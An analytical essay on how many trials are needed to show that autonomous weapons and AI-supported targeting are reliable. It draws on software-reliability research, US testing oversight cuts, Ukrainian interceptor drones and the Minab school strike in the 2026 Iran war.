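| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The limit an army should choose depends on the weapon and where it will be used. On the road where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, keeping wrong flags to 1 in 20 would mean the drone could attack no more than about 1 civilian vehicle in 1,900. Showing that would take about 5,700 trials without an error.

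Showing that a machine is better than people takes far fewer trials when the people are poor at the task. If soldiers wrongly attack 1 civilian vehicle in 20, the drone needs 59 perfect trials to show that it does better. If they wrongly attack 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995.

Testers have to decide before they start how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 4,740 trials if they see one. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

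Requiring a perfect run can also reject good weapons. A drone that fails once in 10,000 encounters on average, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

Each speed setting needs its own evidence too. If a commander can set the drone to decide after one, three or ten seconds, its failure rate may differ at each setting, so a perfect test run at ten seconds doesn't guarantee reliability at one. Testers can replay the same recorded video at all three settings, but they can't reuse a live flight this way.

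### When the trials don't resemble the war

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, and that the weapon stays the same, but war undermines all three assumptions.

An army could quickly reach the number of trials in the table by filming 3,000 civilian vehicles on a busy road in a day or two, but those vehicles would share the same road, weather and light. The fault that makes every drone attack the wrong vehicle when low sun falls on a wet road appears on only 2 days in 100. If the testers run 150 trials a day for 20 days, there is a 67% chance that none of those days has these conditions. The drone would then pass all 3,000 trials even though its true failure rate is 2%, twenty times the limit that the trials were supposed to check.

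For a fault like this, the number of different days matters more than the number of vehicles. By the same formula, the testers would need 149 days without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 day in 50 is bad. Using several test sites at once would shorten the testing, provided their weather differs.

Testing can also miss failures that occur only in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the drone makes no mistakes on any kind of road in the test, but a tenth of its wartime encounters happen in snow, where it attacks 1 civilian vehicle in 20. Its overall failure rate would be 1 in 200, five times the limit, and more trials on dry roads would never have revealed this. An enemy can also create new conditions deliberately, and in Ukraine opponents have countered new weapons within weeks or months.

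The weapon also changes. Even when engineers only repair a fault that the tests revealed, the earlier trials were of a different version of the drone.

### A new version every six weeks

Suppose the drone's makers replace its software every six weeks to keep up with the enemy. If testers ran about 71 trials a day, they would need all 42 days to complete the 2,995 trials for each version, and would finish just as the next one arrived. At 100 trials a day, they would finish in 30 days, leaving the army 12 days to use the software if it passed. To finish in the first week, they would have to run 428 trials a day.

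More staff and drones could allow 428 trials a day, but no more than seven days of testing a week. Even 42 days without a failure at one site would show only that failures occur there on fewer than about 1 day in 15. An army that updates its software quickly will therefore have little evidence that the latest version is reliable, but waiting for more evidence gives the enemy longer to study the version in use.

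Sending out an update is much easier than testing it. A representative of SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone maker, said in Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* that the company can update the recognition software in its P1-SUN Long interceptor wherever the crew is, without returning the drone to the factory.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can object that armies never put a soldier through 2,995 trials before deployment. That is true, but machines are easier to test in one respect. If 100 copies of a drone fly 30 trials each, all 3,000 trials are evidence about the same software, whereas testing one soldier reveals little about the next. However, any fault the testers miss will also be in every copy, which is a reason to demand more evidence.

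### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this difficulty long before AI-guided drones. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software for tasks such as flying an aircraft, where designers may want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, the test would still take about 340 years.

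Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would rarely fail together. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, so their versions may share mistakes. To show that joint failures are as rare as independence would make them, testers would have to observe the combined system for as long as before.

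Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person who begins with no opinion about a system's failure rate should believe after watching it run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another s hours without one is:

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one-half. The same holds for trials. If a drone has passed 2,995 in a row and the army knows nothing else about it, the army should expect only even odds that it will pass the next 2,995. If the drone then meets 10,000 civilian vehicles in the war, the chance that it spares all of them is about 23%.

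This is consistent with the first table. A failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 still produces nearly ten failures in 10,000 encounters, and 2,995 trials can't distinguish that rate from a much lower one. An army that sends out thousands of drones may need to rule out failure rates far lower than those it can test for.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that confidence in an extremely low failure rate has to come mostly from evidence other than testing, such as knowledge of how the system works, and that this evidence is seldom strong enough. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that simple software meets its specification. They can't do this for the drone's recogniser, because nobody can write a complete specification of what an army truck looks like. The army can instead make safety depend less on the recogniser, for example by closing the road to civilians first.

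### The driverless-car comparison

Driverless cars show how much evidence a company can gather when conditions are favourable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free rule to American roads, where about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

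Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Such crashes are common enough for the comparison to be informative, but deaths are too rare, because average American drivers would have had only about 1.4 over that distance.

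Waymo also changed its software during those miles, so its record covers more than one version. Pooling the versions is reasonable because the task stayed much the same and the company would have noticed a bad update quickly. Police, insurers and passengers report crashes, and engineers can usually examine a car that goes wrong.

A weapon's makers have few of these advantages. Waymo can map a street, drive it with a person at the wheel, and then carry passengers there the next day. Other drivers are mostly trying to avoid a crash. The truck-hunting drone may go to a road that nobody on its side has seen, where the drivers of army trucks want it to fail. It usually destroys itself, along with much of the evidence. Its makers also have no equivalent of the national crash rate, because armies seldom know how often their soldiers attack the wrong vehicle.

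The comparison still gives some support to people who expect weapons to become reliable. Waymo began with a few streets and expanded as its evidence grew, and an army could start with empty sea or a road closed to civilians. If a war started somewhere the weapon had not been tested, the army would have to resist skipping the remaining stages.

### Who checks American tests

The United States has an unusually strong system for checking tests of new weapons, at least on paper. Each service runs its own trials, but an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

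DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". The office wants more simulation, more statistical planning, and data from every stage of a weapon's life, including troops' use of unfinished versions. It also wants to merge the testing done by contractors, developers and independent testers so that weapons reach troops sooner.

The office has to do this with far fewer people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that he called redundant and not required by law, and estimated that the change would save $300 million a year. The office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing*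 (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes were cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from roughly two to nearly six just after the cuts, and was still almost four in January.

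Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have coloured their views, but the staffing figures make their account plausible. The cuts fell on the office that checks the tests, so they may not have reduced the number of trials, but they made it less likely that an outsider would notice if 3,000 trials had all been run in the same good weather.

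Weapons on fast routes may get even less scrutiny. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a route for fielding new equipment quickly. Some of the office's staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

The public can also check less than before. By 31 July 2026, the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that two Democratic lawmakers, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, had demanded an explanation.

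### Could testing be faster without being weaker?

Hegseth argues for cutting oversight on the grounds that delay is also dangerous. Slow development is a problem. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. Programme managers often blame delays on problems that appear in testing.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) puts much of the blame on plans that were unrealistic from the start, which tests often only expose. GAO wants testers to join a project at the beginning, test in repeated short rounds, get regular feedback from users, and work with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular product. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of this approach, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that receive most of the money largely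 left it out.

Early and repeated testing would ease the conflict between speed and assurance. If testers can start while engineers are still writing the software, much of the testing overlaps with development, and testers can find serious faults while these are still easy to fix. But the final version still needs 2,995 trials of its own, however early testing starts.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 by 12 August 2026. A separate Pentagon order of November 2025 called for modern test facilities but also for less oversight of testing. GAO had not assessed the order's effects.

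Some AI projects also have gaps in risk assessment and monitoring plans. For its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after it entered service, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

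Every system of this kind has some risks, so the four who reported none may have looked less carefully than the six who found some. The three uncertain answers are more worrying, because monitoring is how an army finds out that conditions have changed since the tests. But the survey took place in mid-2025, when some projects were at an early stage, and GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

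The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled. In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right in a particular emergency, but nobody can make that comparison well without an estimate of how often the weapon fails.

### Simulation

A simulator can run a million encounters overnight and put the drone in situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. It is especially good at finding faults. Low sun on a wet road may occur on only 2 days in 100, but a programmer can make it happen in half of the simulated runs, so any fault it causes appears almost at once.

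Careful planning of live tests has some of the same benefit. DOT&E recommends design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for getting the most information from few trials. Suppose five conditions matter, such as light and road surface, and each has three settings. There are 243 combinations, but 18 well-chosen ones include every pair of settings. At least one of them combines low sun with a wet road, whereas 20 randomly chosen days would miss that pair two-thirds of the time. The method works only if the testers think to include sunlight and road surface.

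Simulation is much weaker as evidence of a low failure rate. The simulator can reproduce some of the drone's failures, but it lacks the causes of others, such as an unusual reflection from mud. A million simulated runs can show precisely how common the first kind is, but only live trials can reveal the second. If testers fly 299 live trials and see no failures of the second kind, they can be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 live trials without such a failure, as many as they would need without a simulator. DOT&E therefore wants testers to keep comparing simulated results with physical ones.

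### Evidence from earlier versions

When an army receives an update to a weapon, it usually has evidence from the previous version. If that version completed 30,000 encounters without a failure, the new one is probably reliable too, unless its makers changed a lot.

Testers can count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is a twentieth, the 30,000 old trials count as 1,500, and the new version needs only 1,495 of its own. This would halve the testing, but the result depends heavily on the fraction. At a tenth, the new version would need no trials, and testers can't determine the right fraction from the old trials.

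It may be better to ask how likely an update is to have introduced a serious fault. Suppose experience suggests that 1 update in 20 introduces a fault that causes one failure in every 100 encounters. About 400 trials without a failure would reduce the chance that this update has such a fault from 5% to 0.1%. If the fault caused one failure in every 500 encounters, reaching 0.1% would take about 2,000 trials.

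Old trials are more useful when engineers change only one part of a weapon. A new battery is unlikely to affect how the drone recognises trucks, but retraining the recogniser can alter millions of its settings at once and cause new mistakes with civilian vehicles. Testers can catch some of these mistakes cheaply by running the new version on all the old recordings, as long as the developers did not train it on those recordings.

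### Combat footage

War produces the most realistic data. Maria Varenikova of The New York Times reported in June 2026 that SkyFall trained the P1-SUN Long on more than 10,000 videos of its interceptors attacking Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The company also flies replica Shaheds for practice, but could not fly nearly enough of them to train the software fully. Brave1 says dozens of Ukrainian companies are using such combat videos.

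Even with 10,000 videos, developers can't count a video as a test if the software learned from it, since the software may do well only because it has seen the answer. If they set aside 3,000 videos from training and the software recognised the Shahed in every one, they could be fairly confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, provided the videos were independent. Videos from the same night, with the same weather and tactics, are not fully independent.

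Nearly all interception videos contain a Shahed, so developers can use them to measure how often the software misses one. To measure how often it would mistake a friendly drone or a light aircraft for a Shahed, they also need recordings of those aircraft. When cloud prevented a pilot from finding a Shahed, there is no interception video of it, so the collection probably contains too few of the hardest cases.

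There is less evidence from actual use. Varenikova reports that SkyFall's interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, among thousands of interceptions overall. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from this count because it leaves out failed attempts. Even 60 attempts with no failures would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 20.

Ukraine could collect much better evidence without giving the software more control. Developers could run it in the background on interceptors that people are flying, record what it would have attacked, and compare this with the pilot's choice. With thousands of interceptions over several months, collecting 2,995 comparisons would not take very long. The recordings would have to include aircraft that pilots decided to leave alone, and someone would have to check a sample of the pilots' choices, because pilots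 make mistakes too.

The cost of the drones would not be an obstacle either. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, so 2,995 would be about 6% of one month's production. Realistic targets and trustworthy records of what happened are harder to get, and an army at peace has neither. It would have to use footage from another country's war, with a different enemy and different weather.

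Shaheds are also unusually easy to recognise, since they look much alike and fly against an open sky. On the ground, Varenikova writes, telling friendly forces from enemy ones remains a major challenge. In the exercise she watched in a forest clearing, SkyFall employees played Russian soldiers, and the drone's software locked on to one of them and waited for the pilot's order. Because the only people to find were pretend Russians, the exercise could show that the software detects people, but not how often it would select a civilian.

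## How reliable does a weapon need to be, and does speed raise the standard?

A run of 2,995 perfect trials can show that a drone wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, but not whether that rate is low enough. An obvious standard is what people would have done without the drone, but the comparison is harder to make because an army with faster weapons may also attack far more often.

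### People with and without autonomous weapons

In a 2024 article in *Ethik und Militär*, Wood proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, because reliability depends partly on the user. In a sandy desert, a marine who regularly clears a rifle's breech will get better results from it than a novice.

Wood's harder example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. Wood doesn't consider the missile unreliable, because it does exactly what its users should expect. If it destroys a civilian transmitter, he blames the people who fired it into an area containing both military radars and civilian transmitters.

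A tester could make Wood's comparison by giving two crews the same mission, one with each kind of weapon, and counting the mistakes. The crew with the autonomous weapon includes the people who maintain it. Wood expects a robotic rifleman to need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and their training affects how well it works.

The standard can be much easier to meet when an autonomous weapon is compared with artillery rather than with an ideal soldier. Once an artillery crew has fired at a trench, nobody makes any further judgment before the shells land. Wood suggests that an army could therefore send an autonomous weapon to clear a purely military trench, if it confined the weapon to that place and a short period. The weapon would need to do no worse than shelling.

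But careful users need time. The marine's rifle works because he stops to clean it. An officer reviewing targets might similarly need to stop and check the date of a satellite picture, but can't do that often while approving a target every 45 seconds. A fair test would therefore have to run at the crew's wartime pace.

The conventional crew might also not have attacked at all. Suppose a road is too far behind the front for artillery, and only autonomous drones can reach it. Without the drones, the army would have hit no civilian vehicles there, so even a very low error rate per attack increases the number hit.

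### More attacks can mean more mistakes

Suppose crews with conventional weapons make 100 attacks a week and 5% of them hit the wrong target, which is five mistakes. With autonomous weapons, the same crews make 1,000 attacks a week and 1% hit the wrong target, which is ten mistakes. The number of mistakes doubles even though each attack is one-fifth as likely to be a mistake.

To keep the weekly total at five, the error rate would have to fall to 0.5%. In general:

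required error rate = old error rate × (old number of attacks / new number of attacks)

By this measure, speed raises the standard in proportion to the extra attacks it produces. A defender of the weapons can reply that the total number of mistakes is the wrong thing to hold constant. The conventional crews hit 19 valid targets for each mistake (95 for their five), while the crews with autonomous weapons hit 99 for each mistake.

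The reply is right if the war requires a fixed amount of destruction. Suppose an army has to hit 950 valid targets to win. The conventional crews would need ten weeks and 1,000 attacks, 50 of them mistaken. The faster crews would need about 960 attacks, finish in under a week and make about ten mistakes. In that case speed wouldn't raise the standard, and more civilians would die if the army held the faster weapons back.

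If the army instead keeps attacking at the faster rate for the whole ten weeks, it makes 100 mistakes. It will probably make more, because commanders tend to attack the clearest targets first. As they work down the list, real targets become rarer among the things that look like targets, so a larger share of attacks are mistakes. If the error rate is 1% for the first 100 attacks and 3% for the next 900, the weekly total is 28 mistakes instead of ten.

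### When the mistakes come together

The ten mistakes a week are an average. The errors might be independent, with each attack having a 1% chance of going wrong, or the weapons might share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing in a given week and spoiling every attack that week.

| Weapons | Average mistakes | Chance of more than 20 mistakes | Chance that every attack is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
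| Conventional, 100 attacks | 5 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Autonomous, 1,000 attacks, independent errors | 10 | 0.15% | Almost zero |
| Autonomous, 1,000 attacks, shared flaw | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The last two rows have the same average, but a thousand wrong attacks at once could overwhelm every hospital in a region or bring another country into the war. The danger also builds over time. If a flaw has a 1% chance of appearing each day, it has a 32% chance of appearing at least once in 38 days.

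The damage from a shared flaw depends on how quickly somebody notices it. A flaw that goes unnoticed for six hours spoils 250 attacks if an army makes 1,000 a day, but only 25 if it makes 100. An army that speeds up its attacks tenfold therefore has to find such flaws ten times as quickly to keep the damage the same.

Commanders can limit that damage by sending 50 drones first and checking the results before sending the other 950. If the check catches the flaw, the army makes 50 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. But the army has to wait while someone inspects the wreckage, so it still trades speed for accuracy even if each drone decides instantly. The check would also miss a flaw that only appears later, such as when it starts to rain in the afternoon.

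An army could also buy two kinds of drone with different software. If their flaws are independent, the worst likely case falls to 500 wrong attacks, but the chance that one of the two kinds fails roughly doubles, so the average stays at ten. However, the older research on software reliability found that separate teams often make the same mistakes.

A 2016 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, argued that the debate over who is responsible for a machine's attacks had missed many of the ways autonomous weapons could fail unexpectedly.

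Human organisations make correlated errors too. If 50 crews work from the same outdated map, they can all attack the same kind of wrong target. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on civilian harm, says in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI can make such errors faster if it copies the existing process.

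### Can cheap weapons make up for poor reliability?

Some military analysts think this concern with reliability is misplaced. A $500 drone that hits its target one time in five costs $2,500 per hit. A $5,000 drone that hits nine times in ten costs about $5,600 per hit. An army that wants to destroy as many trucks as possible should buy the cheaper, less reliable drone.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, Ruzic (2026) argues that American procurement gives too much weight to accuracy and reliability and too little to cost per effect, meaning a programme's total cost divided by the confirmed results it achieves. He bases his proposed reforms on this kind of calculation. If a $30 million Reaper drone destroys 100 targets, the cost is $300,000 per target. A $30,000 munition that destroys one target is ten times as cost-effective.

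That comparison assumes the munition never misses. If it hits one time in five, each target costs $150,000, still half the Reaper's figure. The comparison also leaves out the Reaper's missiles and the value of its surveillance. Ruzic's main real-world example is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, which would mean roughly $39,000 to $45,000 per hit, often against equipment worth millions. Ruzic acknowledges that Russian secrecy makes the failure rate hard to check.

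His stronger argument is about time. He says the Lancet's makers respond within weeks when crews report a weakness, whereas Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. A weapon's accuracy in the laboratory predicts little about its performance in battle when opponents will have adapted long before it arrives. He would still report accuracy, but with cost per effect beside it, and he would have ethics boards review battlefield trials within 72 hours.

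A low price helps less when an army has to destroy a particular truck quickly. If misses are independent, the army needs 11 of the $500 drones, or $5,500 worth, for a better than 90% chance of at least one hit. Sending them one at a time and stopping after the first hit costs only $2,500 on average, but takes longer. If all 11 miss for the same reason, such as a roadside jammer, sending more won't help.

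The argument also works only for some errors. An army can make up for misses and attacks on decoys by launching more drones, because these errors mainly waste a drone. But launching more drones also leads to more attacks on civilians and friendly troops. Suppose that out of every 100 cheap drones, 20 destroy enemy trucks, two hit civilian vehicles and the rest hit nothing of value. To destroy 1,000 trucks, the army launches 5,000 drones and hits 100 civilian vehicles. If it launches twice as many, it destroys 2,000 trucks and hits 200 civilian vehicles.

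The cost is $2,500 per truck either way, and it would be the same if the drones never hit a civilian. Ruzic's examples of effects are targets destroyed, missions accomplished and enemy capabilities degraded, with nothing subtracted for civilian harm. Putting a price on a civilian's life is objectionable, but leaving civilian deaths out of the calculation has the same effect as pricing them at zero.

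His proposal to pay contractors for confirmed effects could make this worse. Suppose a drone's makers let its software attack on a weaker match. The drone now hits trucks 25% of the time instead of 20%, and civilian vehicles 4% of the time instead of 2%. The cost per truck falls to $2,000, so the makers look more efficient, but the drones hit 1.6 civilian vehicles for every ten trucks instead of 1. A contract would have to penalise misidentifications heavily to remove the incentive.

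Ukrainian drone makers appear to treat missing a target as a less serious error than hitting civilians. One told Air Force Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The companies sell the drones anyway because a missed truck is tolerable, but those interviewed leave the final decision to an operator because of the risk to civilians.

The case for using large numbers of cheap weapons is therefore strongest where there is nobody to misidentify. Ruzic reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, foresees zones at the front with no people in them, where machines fight each other. An army could reasonably choose weapons by cost per hit in such a zone, but it would need far more reliable ones for the roads behind the front.

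### The Pentagon's bet on speed

The AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026) treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", as did his speech that month. Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, but the strategy doesn't define the term or specify how imperfect alignment may be.

The strategy requires the Pentagon to have the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate blockers. One of its seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the series of steps that ends in an attack.

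Under the strategy, officials must also measure how quickly each leading project deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. The unclassified text includes no instruction to count misidentifications or civilian casualties.

There is a serious argument for this approach. If a new system misidentifies 1% of targets and the old method misidentifies 5%, an army waiting to field the new system makes four avoidable mistakes in every 100 attacks. Enemies may also exploit the delay. Ruzic describes articles in China's official military newspaper by Wang Ronghui, whose doctrine treats the time Western forces spend on human review and certification as an opening to attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that has pressed Congress over gaps in the law, also accepts that faster decisions can change the outcome of a fight.

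The new system's average error rate depends on how likely it is to have a serious flaw. Suppose a flawed version would misidentify 50% of targets. If the chance of getting that version is above about 8%, the new system makes more mistakes on average than the old one, even though it is probably five times as accurate.

Ten independent trials would have a 99.9% chance of exposing a flaw that large. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. An army in a hurry could therefore skip most of the testing and still catch the worst faults, provided it ran the remaining trials in different places and weather.

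*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the Pentagon was right to remove old obstacles but has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced AI models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without expanding evaluation to match. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. GAO's survey found related gaps in individual projects.

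Rushing may even slow the Pentagon down. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. The department also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading projects.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The January strategy doesn't name Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department revised in 2023. The directive requires realistic testing, human judgment over the use of force, and senior review of many new autonomous weapons. It sets no maximum error rate, so an official couldn't learn from it whether 1 mistake in 1,000 is acceptable.

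The directive was still the basis of American policy in July 2026, when Just Security argued that its definitions needed an update. But the January strategy makes the directive less secure by ordering officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy's instructions. The Barrier Removal Board may also be able to waive the directive's requirements, because they are department policy rather than statute, though the strategy doesn't say whether the board's power extends that far.

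Federal law doesn't clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A Senate panel has approved rules on the subject (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but that doesn't make them law.

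Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use these weapons on a larger scale. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

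### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, AI sped up targeting while people kept the final decision. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry say this was more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

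*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets. Amodei had recently said that such models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a different use from generating and ranking targets. According to Newswav, Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

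David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, made the same distinction in Task & Purpose between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it. The war tests the idea that people making the decisions will catch a machine's mistakes at high speed, but because of this distinction it is not direct evidence about autonomous weapons.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so each review could have lasted much longer, but outsiders can't work out how long without knowing how many teams there were.

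### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other reports put it as high as about 175. By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry appeared to show that the American military was responsible, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

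An American official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the full findings reached Central Command in April. The official said that further examination had delayed them because the failures went back years. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not published them by late November, so what follows comes from unnamed officials and is not backed by any public finding.

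In September, Bloomberg reported that the internal review blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite pictures and excessive trust in AI, according to Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, gives a more detailed summary. Its headline names only AI, but the article describes AI as one of several causes.

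In that account, American databases still listed the site as military, although builders had walled the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one of ten people at Central Command, and none of these specialists reviewed the site before the attack.

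Maven's role is the most disputed. According to Erfan's summary, staff used Maven to do hours of target preparation in minutes, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Sources had told Semafor in March that people were responsible (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Crootof (2026) blames the institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

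These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If they are right, the error was in a database, not in a recogniser that mistook a school for a barracks. People working quickly passed the error on, and the missile went where they sent it, so better guidance could not have helped. A slower review might have caught the error if someone had compared the old pictures with new ones. Better software might also have caught it, and Palantir later added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

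The strike also fits the warning about shared flaws. The same database can supply hundreds of targets, so if one entry is out of date, others probably are too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that design flaws can easily cause "outsized problems" because machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

None of this shows that people using AI made more mistakes than they would have made without it. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people with no AI involved, and investigators blamed its overwhelmed crew. Wood's comparison would need error rates for crews with Maven and for similar crews without it. Even a published error rate for Iran would be hard to interpret, because the Pentagon had adopted faster software and cut the staff who check for civilians at about the same time.

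### What the September hearing added

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from the Pentagon.

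In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing warned that human approval might not amount to control as AI leaves less time to intervene. The witnesses were giving expert opinion, not findings about Minab, and they spoke a few days before Bloomberg's report. Their warning is still consistent with research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from the Lavender targeting system as if they were human decisions.

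Feldstein, one of the witnesses, later told O'Connor that he thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. So in this war, at least, faster targeting didn't bring the quick end that would have kept the total number of mistakes down.

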